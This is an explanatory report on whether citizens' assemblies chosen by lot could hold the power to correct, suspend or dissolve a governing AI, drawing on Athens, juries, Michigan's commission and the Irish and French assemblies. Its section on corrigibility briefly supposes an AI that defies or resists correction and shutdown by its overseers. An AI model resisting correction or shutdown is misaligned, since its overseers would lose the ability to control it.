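# Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot as holders of the power to correct a governing AI

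## What is a citizens' assembly, and what would it mean for one to correct a governing AI?

If an AI system one day holds a lasting role in governing, and humans keep the power to overrule it, some identifiable group of humans has to hold that power. One candidate is a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a joint decision or recommendation. Governments have convened such assemblies on electoral reform, abortion and climate policy, but no assembly has ever had the power to correct or remove an AI.

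The more familiar candidates each have a known weakness. The company that built the system would be judging its own product, with its revenue at stake. A national government answers at best to its own citizens, and *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) adds that even democratic governments routinely struggle to do what their constituents want. The United Nations includes almost every country, but it acts through governments, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto a binding resolution. A board of experts might follow the evidence best, but knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. The philosopher David Estlund made this point about expertise in general, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies it to AI.

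The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that a handful of AI companies and a couple of governments now decide for everyone else. She wants a global citizens' assembly to help settle a constitution for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* sketches a randomly selected council that would choose the model constitutions AI firms must adopt to win federal contracts. Both proposals are about writing an AI's rules, which is a different job from overruling an AI already in office.

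### From the lottery to the report

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Citizens' assemblies chosen this way, and similar but smaller bodies (citizens' juries, panels and councils), are no longer rare. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 between 1986 and October 2023, including the smaller bodies.

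Most organisers of citizens' assemblies hold two draws. The textbook version of sortition, which seats people drawn directly from the population, is unrealistic because many people will not agree to take part, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) observe in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Organisers first invite people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. According to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied 289 processes for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, organisers invite at least 2,000 people for a small population and around 30,000 for a country.

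The pool of volunteers seldom looks like the population. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) starts from the fact that different groups accept invitations at very different rates. Young people, rural people and people of lower socio-economic status accept less often, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*. So the second draw is a stratified selection, which is a lottery with quotas among the volunteers. In an example from de Azevedo and Gölz, a panel of 100 must include exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

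Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 1,000 people volunteer, 800 of them graduates, in a country where 40% of adults have a degree, a panel of 100 that matches the country needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates. Each graduate in the pool then has a 5% chance of a seat (40 in 800), and each non-graduate has a 30% chance (60 in 200). Organisers can't give every volunteer equal odds and also ensure that the panel resembles the country in this case, so they choose resemblance. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, meaning that the members represent the population by having a similar mix of traits and views.

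Many different panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the selection software needs a rule for choosing one. A widely used family of algorithms, which began with work by Flanigan and colleagues, makes the volunteers' individual chances as close to equal as the quotas permit. De Azevedo and Gölz built an alternative that gives every valid panel the same chance. It is equivalent to drawing 100 names at random from the pool and redrawing the whole list until one meets the quotas. That would take far too long in practice, so their program gets the same result by counting panels, which worked for 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried. Organisers still set the quotas, but after that this rule gives them no say over who gets in.

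Assemblies usually set quotas for age, gender, region and some measure of income or education. Climate Assembly UK, in 2020, also balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographic traits. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for either approach, because demographic traits do not always track opinions, but balancing by opinion as well can look like rigging. The organisers of an assembly on AI would have to decide whether to set quotas for how enthusiastic or fearful members are about AI.

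The members then spend their first sessions learning about the issue. Specialists have already prepared a list of speakers and an information kit, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long. Experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue present their views and take questions. It is good practice to let members call their own witnesses, but Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that members had a right to request information and speakers in only 35% of processes.

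Discussion moves into small groups, where trained facilitators try to see that everyone speaks. Over several rounds, the members weigh options and draft recommendations, and then they all vote. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* reports that most assemblies have used a majority vote, often with a minority report for the dissenters. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* advises keeping only the recommendations that win 75–80% support. The choice between these two rules could easily decide a vote on whether to switch off a governing AI. The members hand their report to the public authority that commissioned it, which is supposed to reply.

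Česnulaitytė reports that full-scale citizens' assemblies averaged 90 members, 18.8 days of meetings and 47 weeks from first meeting to last, based on six cases with 36 to 161 members. Most processes on record were shorter. Across the OECD collection, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found an average of 3.7 meeting days over 6.6 weeks. These figures exclude preparation, which took 12 weeks or more in about half of the processes for which they had data.

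In the vast majority of cases, assemblies produced advice, and authorities often took it. Among the 55 cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could trace what happened next, the authority carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% and none of them in 11%. That record is decent, but the sample is small, and an authority that shelved a report probably had little reason to document doing so. Advice is not enough for correcting a governing AI, because an official who may decline the assembly's order to suspend the AI holds the power that the assembly is supposed to have.

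### Correcting, dissolving and overriding

In this report, a governing AI is an AI system that holds a lasting public role in governing and is more capable than its overseers in much of its work. Correcting it means changing its instructions or limits, suspending it, or undoing its decisions. Dissolving it means permanently ending its role. Override power is the recognised authority to correct or dissolve the AI against its judgement.

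An AI could check whether countries are keeping to an emissions treaty and fine those that are not. Telling it to spare countries that have just had an earthquake, suspending it for a month, or cancelling a fine would each be a correction. Handing the whole job back to human inspectors would be dissolution. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, describes a similar arrangement in which the AI works within a fixed domain and national and local institutions keep control of everything else. In this arrangement, human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and its mandate lapses unless they periodically renew it.

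The people with the authority to stop the treaty AI may not be the ones with physical control over it. For example, an assembly could have the right to stop it while only engineers, who have no such right, have access to the servers. Besides a working off-switch, Rost requires that the authority rest with identifiable human institutions and that using it not demand abilities those institutions lack.

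### Five steps, of which an assembly performs two

Using override power takes five steps: noticing a problem, obtaining evidence about it, judging that evidence, deciding what to do, and having the decision carried out. An assembly of the kind described above judges the evidence and decides what to do, but it depends on other people for part of the judging and for the other three steps.

Ninety people who meet at weekends will not notice that the treaty AI has begun to fine small states more heavily than large ones, though auditors, journalists or the small states might. Even full-time monitors may struggle, because AI agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) covers this difficulty in its discussion of oversight. A standing assembly, which is permanent but rotates its members, could at least receive complaints. An assembly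 for a single question has to wait until somebody calls it, and whoever decides when to call it holds a share of the override power.

The evidence also comes from outside the assembly, including logs and test results from the developer, findings from auditors, and explanations from the AI itself. It reaches members through a secretariat, the organisers, facilitators and expert advisers who run an assembly and prepare what its members see. Česnulaitytė found that in the OECD's cases, private firms that specialise in this work ran 37% of processes and non-profits ran 29%. Members can ask for more evidence, but they have to know what to ask for.

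Judging the evidence involves two questions: what the AI did and why, and whether that was acceptable. The forum essay *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that technical diagnosis should be left to specialists, because it requires speed and expertise and may involve information too dangerous to spread. Assemblies would set values beforehand and review the conduct of institutions afterwards. In the treaty case, specialists might establish that the heavier fines came from patchy data on small states, and the assembly would decide whether this was unfair enough to act on. The two roles are not fully separate, because members who cannot check a diagnosis must still choose which specialists to believe. Rost also doubts that any group of people could independently evaluate an AI far more capable than they are.

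An assembly can plainly vote on a remedy by itself, but practitioners' own advice gives some reason for caution. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint a Kettering Foundation checklist of issues unsuited to public deliberation, including those that are solely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. "Should we shut it down tonight?" needs only a yes or no and requires an immediate response, and it may also be solely technical. "Under what limits should it go on fining states?" fits none of these categories. So an assembly looks better suited to slow corrections, and to the periodic renewals in Rost's scheme, than to emergencies. For emergencies, *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* proposes that an assembly help draw the limits in advance and that officials act within them.

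After the vote, engineers have to change the instructions or cut the power, and a government or court has to back them if the operator refuses to comply. The tools may also fail. A kill-switch triggered by particular events works only if its designers foresaw those events, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, and some actions of an AI agent may be impossible to reverse. A supreme court depends on others in a similar way, since it commands no police force and its rulings take effect because officials expect to obey them.

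### An AI that accepts correction

None of this works unless the AI cooperates. AI safety researchers call this property corrigibility. Rost uses a definition from Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent cooperates with corrective interventions, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even though it has incentives to resist. Researchers don't yet know whether anyone can build this property into a system capable enough to resist.

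The case for an assembly has to assume that the AI is willing to accept correction. If the AI defied its overseers, it would matter little whether they were a parliament, a panel of engineers or 200 people drawn by lot. Rost similarly assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and concedes that the question of governance would otherwise be moot.

This is a large assumption, and it still leaves several questions open. An AI can obey every order it receives and still be badly wrong. It can argue hard against an order before the assembly's members vote, and it may have supplied much of what they know. A general willingness to be corrected also does not determine whose orders the AI should follow if the developer, a president and an assembly send it conflicting instructions.

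No assembly has held override power, so the evidence has to come from political theory, experiments and assemblies with other tasks. An assembly would have to meet four tests: representativeness, competence, independence and acceptance. To be representative, its members should resemble the people the AI governs, who may be the whole of humanity. To be competent, they must be able to tell from evidence that others supply whether the AI needs correcting, and do so soon enough for the correction to help. Independence means freedom from capture, which is control by an interest the assembly exists to check, such as a government, the developer, the secretariat or the AI. Acceptance means that people who were never invited to serve, and the officials and engineers who must act on the vote, treat it as binding on them.

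## Have randomly chosen citizens ever held binding power?

Randomly chosen citizens have held binding power, and the oldest case is also the closest to correcting a governing AI. In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, citizens drawn by lot could strike down what the Assembly had voted, fine the politician who had proposed it, and stop an official from leaving the country until he had accounted for his year in office. Later examples are narrower. Trial juries decide single cases, and a commission in Michigan draws electoral districts. East Belgium and Paris have made citizens' assemblies a permanent part of government, but elected politicians keep the final vote.

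### Athens

The Athenian Assembly, open to all adult male citizens, voted on war, taxes and most public business, but the courts could overrule it. According to the standard modern history, Mogens Herman Hansen's *The Athenian Democracy in the Age of Demosthenes* (1991), the city chose 6,000 jurors by lot each year from volunteers aged 30 or over. On court days, a second lottery among the jurors who turned up decided who would sit and in which court. Private disputes went to 201 or 401 jurors and political cases usually to 501, sometimes to a thousand or more.

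By the later fourth century this daily lottery used a machine called the kleroterion, a stone slab with columns of narrow slots. Each juror handed in a ticket with his name on it, and an attendant pushed the tickets into the slots, so that every row held several names. Black and white balls then dropped one at a time from a tube on the side. A white ball meant everyone in the next row would serve that day, and a black one meant they all went home. Those who stayed drew a lettered token that assigned them to a court. Each of the ten tribes ran its own draw, so every jury mixed the tribes, which is a simple form of stratified selection. The procedure also made bribery difficult, because nobody knew until that morning which jurors would hear which case.

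No professional judge directed the jurors. They listened to both sides, with a water clock limiting the speeches, and voted by secret ballot without discussing the case. A simple majority decided, a tie acquitted, and there was no appeal. A trial took a day at most.

One kind of case, the *graphe paranomon*, was a prosecution for proposing an unlawful decree. Any citizen could swear that a decree broke the law, even while the Assembly was still debating it, and his oath suspended the decree until a court ruled. If the jurors agreed with him, the decree was void and its proposer paid a fine, which could be ruinous. If fewer than a fifth of them agreed, the prosecutor himself owed 1,000 drachmas. That penalty didn't stop politicians from using these prosecutions against one another, and one politician, Aristophon, boasted of 75 acquittals. An equivalent for the treaty AI would let any member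 state freeze a fine until an assembly ruled on it, and would penalize states that froze fines frivolously.

After 403 BC the Athenians also took the final vote on permanent laws away from the Assembly. According to Hansen, it went to panels of *nomothetai* (lawmakers), whom the city drew for a single day from the same 6,000 jurors. The panels heard arguments for the new law and for the old one, then voted. Historians dispute his reading. A commenter on the blog post *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* says that Mirko Canevaro attributes it to a mistranslation. The commenter adds that the panels sat in silence, and knows of no ancient precedent for the small-group discussion that modern assemblies rely on. Athens is therefore good evidence about lotteries and binding votes, but tells us very little about facilitated deliberation.

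The audit, or *euthynai*, may be the most useful of these institutions for thinking about a governing AI. When an official's year ended, auditors drawn by lot examined his accounts and brought him before a court of 501, even if nobody suspected him of anything or had called for an inquiry. For a few days afterwards, any citizen could lodge a further complaint about his conduct. He could not leave Attica or dispose of his property until he had passed.

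The people who held these powers were a small minority of those who lived under them. Hansen estimates that there were around 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were excluded from the lottery, although the courts could condemn them.

The power to correct also failed at times when Athens most needed it. In 406 BC the Assembly wanted to try a group of generals together, on a capital charge, for leaving shipwrecked sailors to drown. A citizen named Euryptolemus tried to block the motion with a *graphe paranomon*. Xenophon, a contemporary, reports that he withdrew it after the crowd shouted against him and another speaker threatened to have him judged along with the generals. The court that could have stopped the vote therefore never sat. Athens executed six of the generals and soon regretted it.

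The most famous failure of an Athenian jury was the trial of Socrates in 399 BC, when about 500 jurors tried him for impiety and for corrupting the young. In Plato's account, a shift of thirty votes would have acquitted him. The jurors then had to choose between the penalties proposed by the two sides, death and a fine, and they chose death. Plato has Socrates complain that other cities took several days over a capital case, and that with more time he might have persuaded the jurors. Many historians suspect that they were punishing him for his links to men who had helped to overthrow the democracy, and an amnesty forbade prosecuting anyone openly for that. Nobody can be sure, since the jurors gave no reasons. They had the power to impose death, but the vague charge, the one-day limit and the choice between only two penalties left them with hardly any means of checking one another's judgement.

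### The trial jury

Juries in English-speaking countries are still chosen by lot and make binding decisions, but under much tighter controls. A judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear and tells them what the law is. They answer a narrow question, usually whether the prosecution has proved a particular charge. They discuss it in private, which Athenian jurors did not do, and generally need more than a bare majority. Courts in England and Wales ask for unanimity but can accept ten votes out of twelve after a couple of hours. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), every American state has required unanimity to convict someone of a serious crime. Jury service is also compulsory, so jury pools depend less on who volunteers than pools for citizens' assemblies do.

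Jury trials have used this design for centuries, and officials carry out even the verdicts they think are wrong. This is decent evidence that a decision by twelve strangers can bind people who had no say in choosing them. The evidence also applies to a governing AI, but with two difficulties.

A supermajority rule favors the outcome that applies when jurors can't agree. In a criminal trial that outcome is no conviction, because most people think it worse to imprison the innocent than to free the guilty. For the treaty AI, somebody has to choose the default. If suspending the AI takes ten votes out of twelve, a split assembly leaves it running, but if renewing its mandate takes ten votes, the same split removes it.

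Jurors also don't have to give reasons for their verdict. A jailer can release an acquitted defendant without knowing the jury's reasons, but engineers who must change an AI's instructions need to know what the assembly objected to. A verdict without reasons is enough to suspend or dissolve an AI, but it would be a poor way to make more specific corrections.

### Michigan's commission

The best modern test of binding power for citizens drawn by lot comes from the redrawing of electoral districts in the United States. States redraw these districts after the census every ten years. Legislators usually draw the boundaries, which lets them choose which voters are in their own districts. In 2018, Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to give the job to 13 citizens.

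The amendment, in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*, bars recent candidates, party officers, lobbyists, legislative staff and their close families from the commission. The secretary of state mails applications to 10,000 randomly chosen voters, though anyone eligible may apply. A weighted lottery then cuts the applicants to 60 Democrats, 60 Republicans and 80 people who support neither party. The four party leaders in the legislature may strike out up to 20 names in total. A final draw picks four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who support neither party. More than 9,000 people applied for the first commission.

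The commission adopts a map by a majority that includes at least two members from each of the three groups, and the map becomes law 60 days after publication without a vote by the legislature or the governor's signature. If the members deadlock, they rank one another's maps by points, and if that fails, the secretary of state picks one at random, so a minority can't simply block every map. The legislature must fund the commission at a fixed minimum. Members receive at least a quarter of the governor's salary, hire their own lawyers and consultants, and can lose their seats for misconduct only if ten members vote for removal.

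The results were good by the standard voters cared about most. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, considers the first round an overall success, with members who were mostly genuine outsiders and maps that scored exceptionally well on fairness between the parties. Bagenstos, a law professor at the University of Michigan, helped draft the amendment, so he isn't neutral, but he is frank about what went wrong.

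In December 2023, three federal judges struck down 13 Detroit-area districts, seven in the state House and six in the Senate, because the commission had drawn them mainly by race. Kethledge (2023) wrote the court's opinion in *Agee v. Benson* from a transcript of more than 10,000 pages, which recorded nearly every word the members had spoken and is an unusually detailed record of randomly chosen citizens working with experts.

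The members knew that federal law forbids states from weakening a minority's votes, either by scattering its voters across many districts or by packing them into a few. They hired a political scientist, Lisa Handley, and a voting-rights lawyer, Bruce Adelson. Handley told them that Black voters could elect the candidates they preferred in districts where they made up as little as 35 or 40% of the voting-age population. She said she was not advocating districts at that level. Adelson treated her figures as a ceiling and warned that going above them would break the law. Kethledge counted more than 100 times that Adelson gave this advice, directly or indirectly, and found no support for it in the Supreme Court's decisions.

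Detroit is almost 80% Black, so the members could meet the targets only by running long, thin districts out into the white suburbs. The share of Black voters in one House district was 79% in the draft of 28 September 2021, 67% two days later and 40% by 5 October. In the final maps, the share was between 35% and 45% in 12 of the 13 districts. It was 19% in the other, mostly because the members had used that district to lower the share in the one next to it.

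Handley's analysis had a flaw that a layperson could understand. It used figures from general elections, but Detroit votes so heavily Democratic that the real contest is the party's primary. A former Justice Department lawyer had told the commission months earlier to look at primaries, and one member, Rebecca Szetela, later raised the same concern in writing. At the 4 October meeting, another member, Anthony Eid, said that the Democrat would win these seats anyway, so the choice was made in the primary, which the analysis did not cover. Adelson replied that "we have to work with what we have", and the members carried on.

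They also had software meant to check whether Black voters' preferred candidates would win in each draft district. It always predicted that they would, because it used the same general-election results. An assembly gains little from a second source of evidence that shares the first one's mistake.

Residents also objected. More than 200 people spoke at a nine-hour hearing in Detroit, and most were highly critical. A week later the commission held its only closed meeting, where the advisers dismissed much of the criticism as misinformation. Two members then redrew some House districts to reunite neighbourhoods, but first checked with Adelson that they could do so on those grounds. The changes raised the Black share in several of the districts.

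In December, less than three weeks before the final vote, Handley emailed the commission's staff that she had found "a serious wrinkle" in her work. Szetela heard about it indirectly and accused the commission's general counsel, Julianne Pastula, of telling staff to keep it from the members until the week of the vote. Handley eventually told Szetela that without primary results "we simply do not know" what would happen. On the day of the vote, Szetela asked for changes, others said there was no time, and the commission adopted the maps.

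Janet Neff, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but thought the opinion too harsh. She pointed out that the pandemic had delayed the census data by six months, that both advisers were highly respected, and that the members had worked hard at a job nobody had done before. She added that the state's earlier maps were drawn in private, so nobody will ever know whether race was the main consideration in those too. Her point about the earlier maps is fair, but the case still raises doubts about the design, because diligent members who had reputable advisers and had raised a correct objection themselves still adopted unlawful districts.

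Bagenstos blames the rules as well as the people. The amendment tightly restricted party insiders but put no similar limits on experts. The commission hired only one outside lawyer for voting rights, and its general counsel saw her job as enforcing his advice. Sortition's supporters say that experts should be "on tap and not on top", but Bagenstos thinks they have too often used the slogan to dismiss the problem.

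The Supreme Court declined to pause the ruling, according to Democracy Docket, a site that follows election lawsuits, and the commission had to fix its own maps. In January 2024 the members voted unanimously to start new maps with the racial data switched off wherever possible. They published twelve Senate options and held three hearings in Detroit. The plaintiffs did not object to the map the commission chose, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, in its second *Agee v. Benson* ruling (2024), approved it for the 2026 elections. The new map had two Senate districts where minorities were the majority. So a body of citizens drawn by lot could learn from a serious error after a court with different advisers pointed it out.

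Four weeks after the first ruling, two state representatives introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), a proposal to abolish the commission and return redistricting to legislators. The commission's article was still in the state constitution in July 2025. Because the article is in the constitution rather than an ordinary statute, a hostile majority in the legislature cannot repeal it alone.

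### East Belgium and Paris

Michigan's commission exists for one task each decade, but two places in Europe have given citizens drawn by lot a continuous role. Like the better-known assemblies in Ireland and France, these bodies make proposals that elected politicians can refuse.

The parliament of East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, voted in February 2019 to create two linked bodies. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 chooses topics, and a new panel of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, deliberates on each one. Council members are drawn by lot from former panellists, meet monthly and serve for 18 months, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. *45 ideas on the future of housing* reports that a member of the parliament's administrative staff runs the secretariat.

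The recommendations do not bind anyone, but the law guarantees an answer. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), parliament must debate the recommendations twice within a year of a panel's report, and the council monitors what ministers do about them. The housing panel presented 45 recommendations in March 2022, a parliamentary committee responded that July, and parliament discussed a progress report in November 2023. Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* says that the authorities have carried out the recommendations to varying degrees, and highlights a 2024 reform of housing law.

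Carnegie UK had counted six rounds of the process by July 2026. It credits them with easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and money to attract young people into nursing. In 2022 a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group asked for a total ban, which came into force in 2025. The region's digital strategy also includes several recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. Carnegie UK and Mehr Demokratie both favour this kind of participation, and neither shows what parliament would have done without the panels. Still, this is a useful record for a body without a vote, although none of the measures asked politicians to give up power.

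Paris has had a standing Citizens' Assembly of 100 residents since 2021, with a new draw for each term. Its members can choose a subject and, with help from city staff, write a bill that the elected Council of Paris then votes on. In July 2024 the council adopted the first such bill, on homelessness. A bill is stronger than a recommendation because councillors have to accept or reject a specific text. But the council created the assembly, and the councillors elected in March 2026 can change or end it.

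East Belgium's council can choose what to examine, a power Michigan's commission lacks. A similar council could call an assembly on a governing AI without waiting for the AI's operator to do so. The assembly's decision would also need to be binding, which East Belgium has never tried.

### What made the power usable

In Athens and Michigan, the decision took effect without approval from the people it constrained. An Athenian court's verdict cancelled a decree, and a Michigan commission's map becomes law on a fixed date. Starting the process did not depend on the goodwill of those under review either. In Athens it began with a citizen's oath or the end of a term of office, and in Michigan it begins with the census. Money also mattered. Athens paid its jurors, and Michigan's legislature cannot withhold the commission's funding.

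The questions were also limited. Jurors decided whether a decree was lawful or a defendant guilty, and Michigan's members worked from a ranked list of criteria. None of them had to decide in the abstract how a city or state should run. An assembly reviewing the treaty AI would want similar limits, such as a mandate written in advance and a list of grounds for suspending the AI. An audit on a fixed date, as in Athens, would fit the expiring mandate that Rost proposes.

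The Michigan case adds a requirement that Athens did not face in the same way. Members who cannot do the technical work themselves need advisers who disagree with one another, and they need to hear bad news as soon as the staff have it. Michigan's members had neither, and the public transcript and the federal court made up for this only after two years and one set of state House elections.

None of these bodies oversaw an agent more capable than its members. Athenian jurors judged generals who knew far more about war than they did, but rival generals and politicians were eager to explain what the accused had done wrong. In Michigan, the experts' mistake was simple enough for a member to describe in a few sentences at a public meeting, but the commission still did not act on it. A governing AI could make a mistake that no member or rival expert can spot.

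## What became of the recommendations of the Irish and French assemblies?

The best-known modern citizens' assemblies, in Ireland and France, only gave advice. In Ireland, some of that advice led to constitutional changes. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and removed a near-total ban on abortion in 2018, each time after a body that included randomly chosen citizens had recommended it. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on subjects another assembly had considered. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on an assembly's climate proposals "without filter", but its members later rated his government's response 3.3 out of 10.

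### Ireland, 2012 to 2018

To change Ireland's constitution, both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, must pass a bill, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. A citizens' assembly can't start either step.

The Convention on the Constitution, which met from December 2012 to early 2014, combined 66 citizens, whom a polling company picked to match the population, with 33 politicians and a chairman. The coalition government gave it eight topics, including same-sex marriage, which the Labour Party wanted and its larger partner, Fine Gael, was wary of. In April 2013, 79% of the members voted in favour of allowing it. The government agreed to hold a referendum, and in May 2015, 62% of voters said yes.

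On the same day, 73% of voters rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The proposal had also come from the convention, where only about half the members supported a lower age. The government had also promised a referendum on letting 16-year-olds vote, but later dropped it.

The next body, which ran from 2016 to 2018, had no politicians. Its 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, considered five subjects. The most contentious was the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983 by 67% to 33%. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so made almost all abortion illegal.

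After five weekends on the subject, the members voted in April 2017. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reported that 87% opposed keeping the amendment as it stood. The members voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than repeal it, according to The Journal's *No repeal*, and they wanted the new text to leave the matter to parliament. The ballot results on the Citizens' Assembly's website show that 64% said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons.

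Laffoy reminded the members that none of this could happen without a referendum, as Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* reported. A parliamentary committee spent autumn 2017 considering the members' report. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to replace the Eighth Amendment with a sentence that allows parliament to regulate abortion by law.

The assembly's 64% and the country's 66% measure different things. The first is the share of members who wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons, and the second is the share of voters who voted to repeal the Eighth Amendment. The assembly figure closest to the referendum result is the 87% of members who opposed keeping the amendment unchanged, although some of them may have wanted only a modest change. On that comparison, members were about 20 points more liberal than voters, and the earlier convention was 17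 points more liberal than the country on marriage. The sessions may have changed members' minds, or people willing to give up their weekends may have been more liberal from the start.

Parliament also passed a narrower law than the assembly had asked for. According to Her.ie, the 64% were 52 members, of whom 25 wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 23 wanted 22 weeks and 4 wanted no limit. So 27 of the 52 wanted a later limit than the 12 weeks in the law of December 2018, or none. According to IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws*, 72% of members supported abortion for socio-economic reasons and 80% supported it for foetal abnormalities unlikely to be fatal. The law permits neither after 12 weeks.

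### The two referendums of March 2024

A third Irish body, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, reported in June 2021. It recommended that the constitution protect family life without limiting that protection to families based on marriage. It also recommended replacing a 1937 clause about a woman's "life within the home" with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community.

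The government put its own versions of these ideas to voters on 8 March 2024. Its family amendment extended recognition to "other durable relationships", a term it did not define. On care, the assembly had recommended that the state have a duty to provide support, including for care in the wider community. The government's care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care, and mentioned only the care that family members give one another. Some disability campaigners opposed it because they thought it left care to relatives. Other opponents wanted to keep the existing text.

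Voters rejected the family amendment by 68% to 32% and the care amendment by 74% to 26%. The assembly's own wording was never on the ballot, so the results don't show whether the public would have accepted it. A parliamentary committee had drafted text much closer to that wording, but the government chose not to use that draft. The episode shows how much power lies with whoever turns a recommendation into a legal text.

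### Assembly, referendum or timing?

In 2015, Irish voters decided on two proposals from the same convention on the same day. They easily approved same-sex marriage but heavily rejected a change to the minimum age for presidents. The 99 citizens who discussed abortion before the 2018 referendum also reported on fixed-term parliaments, but no referendum followed that report. Good deliberation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 2015 and 2018 results, which supporters of sortition often credit to the assemblies.

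A guaranteed referendum doesn't ensure that a recommendation is adopted either. In Canada, British Columbia and Ontario each promised in advance to hold a referendum on the exact voting system that a citizens' assembly recommended. British Columbia's proposal won 58% of the vote in 2005, short of the 60% it needed, and Ontario's won only 37% in 2007.

Timing explains more, since polls showed clear majorities for same-sex marriage before the Irish convention first met. Abortion had been a national scandal since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died in a Galway hospital that had refused her a termination during a miscarriage. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ in 2018, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. People misremember their old opinions, but if this is roughly right, the assembly changed few voters' minds. Irish voters had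 also legalised divorce in 1995, by less than a percentage point, without an assembly.

The assembly's influence is clearer in the content of the abortion law. Few leading politicians had publicly backed abortion on request before the assembly did, and the parliamentary committee then adopted it for pregnancies of up to 12 weeks. Most likely, public opinion and a willing government made change possible, the assembly pushed the proposal further than politicians would have gone alone, and the referendum made the result hard to undo. The evidence comes from one country and a handful of votes, which is too little to prove this explanation.

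### The French climate convention

Macron called France's citizens' assembly on climate (a *convention citoyenne* in French) after the yellow-vest protests, which began in late 2018 over a rise in fuel tax. CESE, the advisory chamber that organised it, says the assembly's task was to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The 150 members met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020.

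The political scientist Dimitri Courant observed the whole process. His *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021) recounts that in spring 2019 Macron promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals, and their final report (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2020) passed with 95% of the valid votes, although Courant notes that members had worked in five separate groups and mostly voted on measures they had not examined themselves. The closest vote, at 60%, was on cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h (Bürgerrat, *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*, 2020).

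Macron rejected that speed limit and two other proposals, a tax on dividends to pay for the transition and a change to the constitution's preamble that would have put environmental protection above other freedoms. He promised to forward the remaining 146.

The proposals were weakened mostly afterwards, in negotiations between ministers, lobbyists and convention members, and then in parliament. The main result was the Climate and Resilience law of August 2021. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The government proposed making ecocide (severe damage to the environment) a lesser offence instead of a crime. The convention had also asked for half of all farms to practise agroecology by 2040 and for pesticide use to fall by half by 2025. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found no target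 in the law for either.

The French government's bill kept the assembly's proposed advertising ban in name only. The members wanted to ban advertisements for the products that emit the most, including the dirtiest cars, but the bill banned advertisements for fossil fuels. Two experts observed in the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021) that hardly anyone was running such advertisements, and that energy companies mostly advertise their brands or their renewable energy. The Senate later added a ban for the most polluting cars, but only from 2028. The campaign network Réseau Action Climat (2021) complained that this was too late and ignored the weight of the cars.

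Macron offered a referendum on one of the assembly's proposals, adding the environment and the climate to Article 1 of the constitution. Both chambers first had to agree on a text, but the Senate would not accept that France "guarantees" environmental protection, and the government gave up in July 2021. In *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, submitted in May 2021, the MP Forteza (2021) asked the environment minister, on behalf of a member of the public, about the climate bill's incomplete use of the proposals. She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed that June when her term ended.

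Macron's promise failed partly because he had no power to keep it. A French president can issue some decrees and send bills to parliament, but he can't stop deputies and senators from amending the bills. An official who promised to carry out an assembly's decision to correct an AI would be in the same position if a legislature, a court or the AI's operator could change or block the correction.

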